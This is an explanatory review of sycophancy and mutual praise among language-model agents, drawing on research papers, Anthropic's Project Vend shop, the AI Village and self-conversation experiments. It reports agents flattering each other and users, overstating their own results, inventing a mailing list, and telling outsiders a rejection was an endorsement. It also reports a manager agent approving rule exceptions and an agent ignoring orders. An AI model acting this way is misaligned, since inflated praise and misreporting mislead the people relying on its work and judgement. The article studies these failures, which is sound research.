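# Mutual praise among language-model agents and its effect on the ideas they produce together

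## What is mutual praise among language-model agents?

Mutual praise among language-model agents is the approval that AI agents give one another's proposals when they work together, whether or not the proposals deserve it. It is mostly a concern in brainstorming. If every agent welcomes and builds on every suggestion, the group can finish with a long plan whose main weakness no agent mentioned. Few experiments measure this praise directly. Most measure something related, such as how often agents agree or how similar their ideas are, so it helps to define the terms first.

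### Agents, shared transcripts and preference training

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that has a role, a task and often tools, such as web search, and that acts over many turns. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that read and answer one another's messages while working on a task. The same model can fill every role. For example, a developer can create two agents by giving one copy of a model a writer's instructions and another copy an editor's.

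The agents usually write to a single shared transcript. AG2's *GroupChat*, a guide to a software framework for building agents, describes a manager program that picks the next speaker and sends that agent's message to all the others. Microsoft's *Group Chat* gives an example in which a writer, an illustrator and an editor take turns in a fixed order to produce a children's story. Two details of that code are relevant to praise. Each agent receives the others' messages as user messages, the format normally used for a person's words. The editor is told to approve the draft by replying with the word APPROVE, which also ends the chat.

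Preference training is the stage at which developers train a model to give the answers that human or automated raters prefer. Its best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the dominant method for finishing commercial models, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026). Raters often favour agreeable answers, which is the usual explanation for why models flatter.

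### Producing ideas and choosing among them

Brainstorming involves both producing ideas and choosing among them. Encouragement may well help agents produce ideas. *YES AND* (2025) describes a brainstorming system modelled on improvised theatre, in which agents with different specialities are designed to accept ideas and build on them. But to choose among ideas, an agent has to say at some point what is wrong with a proposal. Some systems give this job to a critic, an agent assigned to find faults.

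The two tasks have two measures, idea quality and idea diversity. Idea quality is how new, useful and workable an idea is, according to judges or the results of carrying it out. Idea diversity is how many distinct ideas a set contains, with variants of one idea counted once. A group can do badly on either measure. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports that Evan Ratliff's team of agents took 12 meetings to come up with a company logo, a chameleon inside a brain, and that most of their ideas before that were too generic.

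In this invented example, two agents, A and B, plan how a town library could attract teenagers. A proposes a Saturday homework club. B calls the club brilliant (*praise*) and suggests an app for booking places (*addition*). A says the app turns a good idea into a great one (*praise*) and suggests giving teenagers points for each visit (*addition*). B calls the points inspired (*praise*) and suggests that local shops sponsor prizes (*addition*). A calls the plan a model for libraries everywhere (*praise*) but says the app's name could be shorter (*criticism*). B compliments A's eye for detail (*praise*) and proposes a gold tier for the most generous sponsors (*addition*).

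The exchange contains five pieces of praise, four additions and one criticism, of the app's name. Neither agent asks whether teenagers are free on Saturdays. The plan has grown a great deal, but it is still a single idea, since the app, the points and the sponsors all depend on the club. The agents also never got to the second task, because they had no alternatives to choose between.

The exchange also looks like a praise loop, in which each agent's praise makes the next agent's praise more likely or stronger. The praise grows from "brilliant" to "a model for libraries everywhere" three turns later. This growth doesn't prove there is a loop, because both agents might have praised just as strongly whatever came before. An experimenter could test this by deleting the compliments from an early turn, keeping the proposals, and checking whether the next reply is less enthusiastic.

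### Where it belongs among the forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreement or approval that a model gives to please the other party rather than because the content earns it. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects that a sycophant by definition flatters for advantage, and that language models have no such motives. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues instead treat sycophancy as a pattern in what models write and assume nothing about intent. On that reading, a model is sycophantic when its approval follows the other party's apparent wishes more closely than it follows the merits of the content.

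Sycophancy covers at least three behaviours. A model may abandon a correct answer, as when a user insists that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees. It may validate a person's conduct or self-image, such as by telling someone who treated a friend badly that they acted reasonably. It may also overpraise a person's work, such as by calling an ordinary essay outstanding.

Research has concentrated on models abandoning their answers. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with models openly giving in on checkable claims and only 12 with open praise of a person's abilities, character or work. A good result on one behaviour is weak evidence of a good result on another. Among the models tested, Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests whether models give in on facts, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which is built around personal advice.

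Models' internal activity also suggests that praise and false agreement are separate behaviours. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's internal activity on examples with and without a given behaviour, and took the average difference as that behaviour's "direction". Adding the praise direction while the model was writing produced more praise and left agreement nearly unchanged, and adding the direction for false agreement did the reverse. The main tests used arithmetic and simple facts, with compliments written by the researchers, so the conditions were very different from a planning meeting. Still, the result suggests that developers could stop a model from giving in on facts and find that it flatters as much as before.

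Mutual praise most resembles inflated feedback on a person's work, except that the recipient is another agent. The agents praise each other, and each compliment becomes part of the text that the next agent reads. They also tend not to mention faults, but experts are less sure that this silence is sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but deference through tone or avoidance of critique averaged only 0.21. In the library example, many of these researchers would presumably call "brilliant" sycophantic but hesitate to say the same of the failure to ask about Saturdays, which does more damage.

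Research on language-model agents has mostly defined the problem as agreement, not praise. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) call a debating agent sycophantic when it agrees excessively with another agent and puts harmony ahead of its role in the debate. They list early convergence, copying a peer's confidence, mirroring its language and avoiding conflict as signs. They also measure disagreement collapse, which occurs when a group is divided, at least one agent is right, and the group then fails to agree unanimously on the correct answer. A group that is still split at the end counts as collapsed. Agents can do all of this without complimenting each other, so the collapse rate doesn't measure how much praise they exchange.

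### Four things that look like mutual praise

**Earned praise.** Some proposals are good, and an agent that praises them is doing its job. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, turn the distinction into a calculation for models that talk to people. They add up the strength of every praising sentence in a reply to get observed praise, P. Warranted praise, W, depends on the quality of the contribution, V, and on what one would expect from that person, E:

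W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, and the researchers fitted α and the βs to human judgements. Excess praise is P − W, or zero if W is larger. The researchers compute it separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, then take a weighted sum. E is lower for a five-year-old than for an engineer, so the child warrants more praise for solving the same easy sum. E is harder to set for agents. If E for two copies of one model is what either copy could do itself, then V − E is close to zero for a routine suggestion, and calling the suggestion "brilliant" is excessive.

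We can test whether B's praise depends on the quality of A's proposal by replacing the proposal with a plainly worse one. If A had proposed a Saturday lecture on the library's cataloguing rules and B still wrote "brilliant", the word would carry no information about the proposal. There is some evidence that agents may fail this test. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's replies by how much praise the contributions deserved. Average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest tenth to 8.12 in the highest, while observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Those replies were to simulated human users, so the test still has to be run on agents.

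The replacement should be obviously worse, because people disagree about borderline cases. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled replies for excessive praise reached an agreement score of 0.581, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores or ranks ideas or answers, for this kind of scoring. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives its judge a checklist that includes "That's brilliant!" in reply to an ordinary statement, and excludes flattery that the user asked for. That exclusion matters for agents whose developers instruct them to be supportive, because praise given on instruction may be just as uninformative as praise nobody asked for.

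**Ordinary politeness.** An agent can be courteous and still reject a proposal. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge bad. The model is both polite and independent if it shows understanding for the user's taste and then points out important flaws, but it is neither if it replies with a curt "I like the poem."

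Counting warm words would get these two the wrong way round. Isley and colleagues took human comments telling people on an online forum that they had behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them in a more receptive tone. The verdict survived in 97.9% of cases, yet the rewritten comments scored markedly higher on common measures of social sycophancy. The test, then, is to rewrite an agent's message in flat prose and see whether its verdict holds. "Lovely start, though most teenagers play sport on Saturdays" would still contain an objection, while what remains of B's messages in the library example is an app, some prizes and a gold tier. It's safer to rewrite messages afterwards than to tell the agents to be warmer or colder, since Isley and colleagues found that prompting models to be more receptive can also make them more deferential.

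Conformity means changing a stated answer to match the group, with or without praise. An agent may conform because it had no firm view. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times to see how much their answers varied, then had a user suggest a different option. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 7.0% of cases when its earlier answers had all been identical, and in 77.2% when they had varied. The researchers attribute switching after identical answers to sycophancy, and switching after varied answers partly to uncertainty. The study involved neither praise nor other agents, but its method could also be used to study conformity among agents.

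In the library example, each agent would rate the homework club alone, several times, before any discussion. It would then see the other agent's rating, with every compliment removed, and rate the club again. If its rating changes, the agent has conformed, and praise cannot be the cause. B may also praise without conforming, by writing "brilliant" in the shared transcript while its private rating stays at five out of ten.

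Two copies of one model have learned the same things, so they are likely to share preferences and blind spots. If both favour homework clubs, for example, they will agree about them even if neither is trying to please the other. Such agreement can still do harm. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues in which correlated errors let a majority suppress a correct minority in debate.

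To test this, an experimenter can have each copy work on the task without seeing the other's messages, then count how often they agree anyway. Only agreement above that level can come from the conversation. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) similarly compares copies that debate with copies that correct their own answers in isolation, and it criticizes earlier studies for lacking controls to separate the effect of a peer's message from the effect of the prompt's layout. For praise, a copy of B could score the homework club without being told who proposed it or that anyone will read the score. If the private score is as favorable as the praise in the transcript, that praise probably reflects shared taste. Shared taste wouldn't make the club a good idea, and a copy with the same blind spot would be no more likely to ask about Saturdays.

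## What has been seen when agents work or talk together for a long time?

The fullest records of agents spending days or weeks together come from an office shop, a project called the AI Village and conversations between copies of one model. Observers have mostly quoted the agents' praise rather than counted it, and they tended to pick the strangest or funniest passages. These anecdotes can show that agents praise each other during real work, and sometimes what resulted from a mistake, but not how often the praise occurs. They also can't show that praise caused the mistake, because no comparable group of agents did the same job without the compliments. Many of the models observed are now several generations old.

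### A shop with an AI manager

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a small shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses. An agent named Claudius set the prices and ordered the stock. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the developers added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to pressure Claudius to perform. Both agents ran on the same model, at first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

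Cash set sales targets, and the two agents discussed strategy in a Slack channel of their own. Some of the manager's praise had a basis. In one message Cash commended Claudius's "excellent execution" on a day with revenue of $408.75, or 208% of the target, so a reader could at least check the compliment against a number. (Cash also misstated the gap to the quarterly target by about $64.)

At night the agents' praise grew out of proportion to their sales. Staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had been chatting for hours about "eternal transcendence". In one message Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, citing a rise from $0 to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. Claudius answered "PERFECT!", called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement and listed Cash's superlatives as recognition received. Yet $527 isn't much more than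 the $408.75 that Cash called only excellent in the other message. The exchange looks like part of a praise loop, since Claudius treats Cash's praise as another achievement to celebrate, but only a rerun without the praise could confirm it.

In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, the founders of Andon Labs recall that the agents used up many tokens, the units of text that developers pay for, because they kept sending each other emojis. When the founders grouped the agents' messages by meaning, one cluster was religious or existential.

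Cash's decisions probably cost more. Cash refused over a hundred requests from Claudius to go easy on a customer, but Anthropic found that it approved about eight times as many, which implies at least 800 approvals. Axel Backlund, one of the founders, says on the podcast that Claudius would reply to a strict instruction by explaining that some customer was in a difficult situation, and Cash would agree to make an exception. Anthropic counted approvals, not praise, and some of the exceptions may have been reasonable. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gave up all the revenue from a sale each time it granted either one. Anthropic concedes that the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash.

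A second copy of the model also failed to catch some errors that the first one missed. A product engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea "Brilliant!", and neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The compliment went to a person, so it wasn't mutual praise, but it does show why a manager built on the same model may be a weak check. Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

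The shop did improve. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart with consistent weekly profits from October 2025. Anthropic credits much of this to procedure. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before quoting, and its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item. A third agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise, and Anthropic thinks this worked because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. More aggressive prompting eventually stopped the all-night rambling. However, the developers changed models, tools and prompts over the same months, and employees grew tired of haggling, so it's hard to tell which change had which effect.

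Cash and Claudius have also become less friendly with each other. According to Latent Space, the agents now run on a newer Sonnet model and divide the work well, with Cash handling new projects and Claudius the daily requests. Backlund describes an occasion when Cash ordered Claudius not to buy an item. Claudius had already begun the checkout, didn't see the message in time and cheerfully reported the purchase. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that agents in the same two roles don't always praise each other.

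### The AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do, started the AI Village in April 2025. Agents built on models from several companies each get a computer and internet access, share a group chat and pursue a common goal, usually for one to three weeks. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. Kozobarich, who followed the project from outside, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it has since grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day. Kozobarich calls it a field site rather than a controlled experiment.

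Kozobarich also records the clearest case of mutual praise during brainstorming. The agents had received a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks, and the organisers encouraged them to think of uses for it. Claude Opus 4 proposed a worldwide artwork that a satellite could see. Gemini 2.5 reduced this to a scavenger hunt, but after that the agents only expanded the plan. They added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure, difficulty levels that varied by region and an event that would follow the sun across 24 time zones. They called each other's ideas "brilliant", "highly creative" and "exceptionally well-conceived". OpenAI's o3 began a flowchart with an analytics dashboard and a backup system for emailed submissions. All this took five minutes, and the agents named the result the Global Data Mosaic.

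The Mosaic is a real case that closely resembles the hypothetical library example. Each addition made some sense given the one before, but none helped decide whether a scavenger hunt was a good use of the tool. This doesn't show that the compliments made the plan grow. Kozobarich also describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time on procedure than on policy. They warned each other about getting bogged down in process, then carried on. Kozobarich mentions no praise in that case, so agents may be able to inflate a plan without it.

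AI Digest's staff regard the praise as a general habit. In *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, Tekofsky writes that all the agents do some "sycophantic, unconditional high-fiving" and cheer on each other's mistakes. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 once enthusiastically praised technical advice from o3 that didn't work. Opus 4 also praised itself, sometimes reporting its results as at least twice as good as they were. These impressions carry some weight because they come from people who watched the agents for months, but Tekofsky doesn't count how often the agents cheered good advice or challenged bad advice.

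The Village's best-known mistake involved credulity, which is easy to confuse with praise. In spring 2025 the agents were trying to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with the list's name. All four agents then searched for the missing contacts for four days in a row, or about eight hours of running time at two hours a day, even though several people told them the list had never existed. Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and got the addresses of the other agents and the help desk.

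The other agents took o3's list at face value and wrote it into their memory files, the notes that each agent rereads at the start of every session. After that, each agent had its own notes as evidence that the list was real. *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, AI Digest's timeline of the same project, includes an organiser's message explaining this to the agents. They believed that their sign-up form had received responses which were then lost. The organiser told them that one of them had probably made this up and that they had all recorded it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summary, which AI Digest warns may contain errors, but the timeline includes the organiser's message in full. AI Digest doesn't report that anyone complimented o3 on the list, and if the agents had been just as trusting but never flattered anyone, they would presumably have searched for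 just as long.

The agents don't welcome everything. During the same project, Gemini emailed an image to all the others, who ignored it. In a later role-playing game, some agents were secretly saboteurs and the rules called for suspicion, and the agents came to distrust one another. DeepSeek claimed to find a coded message about eggs in GPT-5's badly indented code, and the group voted GPT-5 out. Kozobarich reports that there was no such message.

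Some errors reached people outside the Village. In a project to reduce global poverty, the agents built a website that checked whether people qualified for benefits and pitched it to charities. Heifer International replied with a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents saved this in memory as "social proof" that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling others that Heifer used it to verify more than 100 million possible beneficiaries. The agents were overrating their own work, which is close to mutual praise, but the false claim came from recording a rejection as an endorsement.

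Stories from the Village also depend on who tells them. Tekofsky describes a later occasion on which the agents couldn't find a spreadsheet for the Global Data Mosaic. The spreadsheet existed, but o3 had forgotten to name it. Staff assumed the agents had imagined another file, and the agents thought the staff were gaslighting them. Kozobarich tells a very similar story in which agents accused humans of gaslighting, but the document was imaginary. If these are the same incident, two careful observers disagree about whether the document existed.

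Newer models have behaved oddly in different ways. In an entry for day 434, when the Village included Claude Opus 4.8 and the newly arrived Claude Fable 5, AI Digest describes agents timing the wait for the next numbered "fragment" and announcing that the wait had reached 57.2 times the previous record. Another group of agents spent that day usefully, preparing an event for which more than 50 people had signed up. The entry describes a great deal of self-absorption but mentions no compliments between agents.

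### Copies of one model with nothing to do

Researchers have also let two copies of a model talk to each other without a task. These studies have an advantage over the stories above because the researchers ran many conversations and reported how many went a certain way. But the agents have no proposals to judge, so the studies measure topics, word use and endings, and any praise is for the other speaker or the conversation itself.

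The first large example appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety-testing report released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave two copies of Opus 4 a minimal opening, such as telling them they had complete freedom, and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then moved to profuse mutual gratitude and spiritual or poetic language, and many conversations ended in emojis or near silence. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, where an attractor is a state that conversations tend to drift towards from different starting points. One interviewee in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, who read the transcripts, describes the same sequence, with "spirals of gratitude" just before the bliss.

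On average, the copies used "consciousness" about 96 times per conversation, "love" 53 times and "perfect" 45 times. "Perfect" appeared in all 200 transcripts, but many uses were in phrases such as "perfect stillness" rather than in compliments.

The length of the conversations also mattered. When the researchers let the copies end the exchange at any point, the copies stopped after about seven turns. Even in these short conversations they discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but they usually finished before the spiritual phase. The bliss therefore seems to have depended on the copies having to keep talking.

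Opus 4 sometimes entered the bliss state even when it had a task. In automated safety tests where Anthropic gave the model a specific job or role, sometimes a harmful one, this happened within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one of these, an automated auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network with encrypted links and cryptocurrency laundering, and ended by writing short verses about a gateless gate. A planning meeting between agents could presumably drift too, although these tests paired the model with an auditor rather than an agent working with it on a shared task.

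For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic ran 200 such conversations per model, again for 30 turns, and sorted them by how they ended. The bliss state disappeared from the Claude 4.5 generation onwards, and other endings took its place.

| Model | Common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss, with affirmations in capitals and celebratory emojis | 32% |
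| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those of the later models Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The average number of emojis per conversation fell from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5, then rose to 37 for Mythos Preview.

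These results may help date the messages between Cash and Claudius. Project Vend began its second phase with Sonnet 4 and later moved to Sonnet 4.5, so the talk of eternal transcendence probably came from Sonnet 4, although Anthropic doesn't say which model wrote it.

The evidence doesn't show that newer models have stopped praising each other. In Anthropic's sample conversation between two copies of Mythos Preview, one copy did challenge the other, remarking that a sentence about its uncertainty had sounded suspiciously smooth. The two then wrote a sonnet together, thanked each other and spent several turns trying to say goodbye. But Anthropic's staff found the same model "disrespectful" when it assigned work to subagents, the helper agents that it directs. It gave them curt orders and explained trivial things at length. Anthropic suggests that the curt orders may simply be efficient. How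 a model talks to a copy of itself when neither has a task seems to be a poor guide to how it treats an agent that works for it.

Many conversations between copies of a model also lost their purpose. Some pairs began by inventing a small task or question to work on, but drifted away from it within a few turns. This happened across the models that Anthropic tested, so improving a model's tone doesn't seem to keep it on a task it set itself.

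### Building more, or breaking off

Other models drift in other directions. In early 2026 a researcher posted informal experiments on an online forum, in which models from many companies each talked to a copy of themselves for 30 turns. The main comparison had only five conversations per model, all starting with an invitation to talk freely, so the results are suggestive at best.

When copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 talked to each other, they tended to build things. One excerpt lists the changes in version 11 of a notebook. The researcher reports no exchange of compliments, so this may be another case, like Hall's constitution, of agents adding complexity without praise. The copies only exchanged text, so they couldn't test whether version 11 was better than version 10.

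The researcher then told GPT-5.2 not to build systems. The conversation started normally, but by turn 22 the copies had produced an elaborate branching scheme for making decisions. When the researcher kept that instruction and added climbing as the topic, the copies stayed on climbing but ended up analysing chains of failures in great technical detail. A climber who saw the climbing discussions thought the copies sounded like people who had read a lot about the sport but never tried it. The copies could keep adding detail indefinitely, and nothing in the conversation could show them that it was useless.

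Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes broke off such exchanges. The researcher paired it with xAI's Grok 4.1, and for many turns it joined in readily. The two invented a colour that stood for mutual recognition between AIs, wrote a covenant in its honour and performed a ritual. Then Sonnet 4.5 said that they were probably stuck in a loop. Grok carried on anyway, and the conversation eventually dwindled to silence.

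In a separate forum experiment, two copies of Sonnet 4.5 discussed their own conversation until one wrote that it was done with such commentary. A reader wondered whether Anthropic's training against sycophancy was responsible. The experimenter then replaced one copy with Kimi K2, another company's model that had not had Anthropic's training, and had it write the eighth message. Kimi also wrote that it was changing direction, which suggests that the earlier messages prompted the break, rather than something peculiar to Claude.

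The experimenter also restarted the conversation between the two Claudes from the seventh message. This time they took longer to turn to something new, first spending several turns expressing gratitude and affection to each other. The same opening could therefore lead to a quick break or a long exchange of warmth, so a single transcript would have been misleading. In the conversation between Claude and Kimi, breaking off didn't lead to anything more useful. The two models set each other increasingly strict word games, Claude described one of Kimi's moves as mastery, and they finished by exchanging palindromes.

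## Why does praise grow, and why do the proposals grow with it?

One proposed cause is that training gives each model a habit of pleasing whoever it is talking to. Another is that models copy the tone of the messages they read. A third is that they find it easier to add to a plan than to cut it. All three could be true at once, but they predict different patterns. If training is the main cause, an agent should flatter from its first message. If imitation is the main cause, praise should start low and climb. If agents find adding easier, their plans should grow even without compliments.

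### Training that rewards agreement

The usual explanation starts with the people who rate answers for preference training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, where a person had marked the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how well each feature predicted the person's choice. Other things being equal, raters somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favoured truthful answers.

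The clearest case of training gone wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. During training, several reward signals score the model's replies, and the model becomes more likely to write replies that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert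 testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

This is good evidence that training can make a model flatter more, since the flattery arrived with one update and OpenAI responded by restoring the old version. It's weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The main reward signal had been restraining flattery, so reward-based training can either increase or reduce it.

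A newer paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that raters like agreement less than the usual explanation implies. It used a model to grade how far each answer validated the user's claim. In the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, raters preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right, so agreeing was not a fault.

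The raters differed most when the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavoured it. So a developer's choice of raters and questions may matter more than any general human taste for flattery.

Automated raters can introduce the same pressure by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Its instructions for social harmony told the rater to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained separate copies of a small Llama model on each of 20 values and on each value's opposite. Models trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for the opposites. The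 difference is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values showed no consistent direction.

The most direct challenge to the usual explanation is *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, then learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and then goes through preference training. On three sycophancy tests, the fine-tuned copies scored at least 92% as high before preference training as after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

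ELEPHANT is the test closest to praise because it counts emotional validation. OLMo 3's score on it rose from 52.9% to 83.9% during fine-tuning and then to 87.9% after preference training. Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for examples that triggered the models' internal activity associated with sycophancy. The sets that triggered it most were all fine-tuning data, and they tended to describe named people and use words such as "pleased" and "glad".

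Yang and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation. Larger commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable share of those example answers, so the raters' tastes could have reached the small models indirectly. The results also don't conflict with the GPT-4o case, since preference training could worsen a habit that it didn't create.

There is strong evidence that training causes flattery, but the evidence that preference training is the main cause is now mixed. All of it comes from models answering people, and most of it measures agreement or validation, not praise. An experimenter could test the explanation on agents by pairing copies of a model from the same stage of training, having each pair plan something together, and counting the compliments. If copies from before preference training praised each other just as much as later ones, preference training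 couldn't be the cause.

### Do models detect the faults they don't mention?

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models agree with false claims despite detecting that they are false, not because they fail to detect it. Pandey studied attention heads in twelve open models. These are small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In every model, many of the heads that responded most to a false statement on its own also responded most when a user asserted something false.

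Pandey then switched off the shared heads in a small model, Gemma-2-2B. Its rate of agreement with users' false claims rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model disagree with users' false claims, rather than recognize that the claims are false. Training can change this behaviour without removing the heads. When Meta updated Llama 3.1 70B to version 3.3, agreement with false claims fell from 39% to 3.5%, and most of the shared heads remained.

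This may not apply to brainstorming, so a developer can't assume that the model already contains an objection that only needs to be drawn out. Pandey found that agreement with opinions involves many of the same heads, but the internal signal they produce is almost unrelated to the one for factual error. Whether a homework club is a brilliant idea is closer to an opinion than to a fact. The tests also used single messages from a user, and Pandey claims only that a signal for error is measurable, not that the model is aware of it.

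### How a slight bias can build up

A model trained to continue text tends to match the tone of what it has just read. A person in the conversation usually brings in something new or gets bored, but two agents can keep responding to each other's tone indefinitely.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the "spiritual bliss" conversations between copies of Claude by comparing them to an experiment with images. When people asked ChatGPT to reproduce an image, fed the result back in and repeated this many times, everyone in the image eventually turned into a grotesque caricature of a black person. The proposed explanation is that the model had a very slight bias towards making images more diverse, which was almost invisible in one copy but accumulated over hundreds.

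On this account, Claude has a slight bias towards warmth and spirituality because Anthropic trained it to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and it plays the sort of character who has those traits. The bias doesn't show when Claude answers a single question about flatworm genetics, but it builds up when each reply becomes the next prompt and nothing outside the conversation corrects it. Sam Bowman of Anthropic told Asterisk that this seems about right. He thinks models learn during fine-tuning to make conversations warmer, and that doing so 50 times in a row produces mantras and spiral emojis.

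Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that if each copy exaggerates the other's enthusiasm, the conversation should become more and more manic, yet it winds down into near silence. Kyle Fish, also of Anthropic, agreed that the conversations pass through distinct phases rather than simply following one path. He was also surprised that bliss built up rather than any of the other tendencies that could have.

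A forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, gives three explanations. The first, presented as the most plausible, is that each turn increases some property of the conversation until it can't go any higher. That property could be enthusiasm, but simplicity, or how hard the messages are to contradict, would fit a quiet ending better. The second explanation is that models prefer bliss. A commenter supported this by noting that Claude described such transcripts as joyous when shown them, but a reply pointed out that calling a state joyous is different from steering towards it. The third is that bliss is a breakdown, for example because identical copies lose track of which one is which.

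Evidence from other companies' models makes it harder to blame Claude's character alone. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversations by models from the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached the spiritual or symbolic phases within the first half and stayed there. The Sonnet 4.5 result appears to contradict Anthropic's finding that bliss disappeared with the Claude 4.5 generation. Definitions may explain the difference, since the paper also counts "symbolic compression" as bliss, which might include the exchanges of single emojis that Anthropic put in a separate category.

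### A toy model of the praise loop

A toy model with invented numbers shows how the build-up could work for praise. Suppose that two identical agents take turns and that

praise next turn = b + g × praise this turn

Here b is baseline warmth, the praise an agent gives after a neutral message, and g is mirroring, the fraction of the other agent's praise that it adds to b. If g is between 0 and 1, praise levels off at b / (1 − g), where each turn's amount equals the next turn's. With b = 1 and a neutral opening message, praise develops as follows.

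| Mirroring (g) | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | Never |

All three pairs are equally warm in their first message, so a test of first messages alone would show no difference between them. When g is close to 1, small changes in mirroring have a large effect. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final level from 10 to 20.

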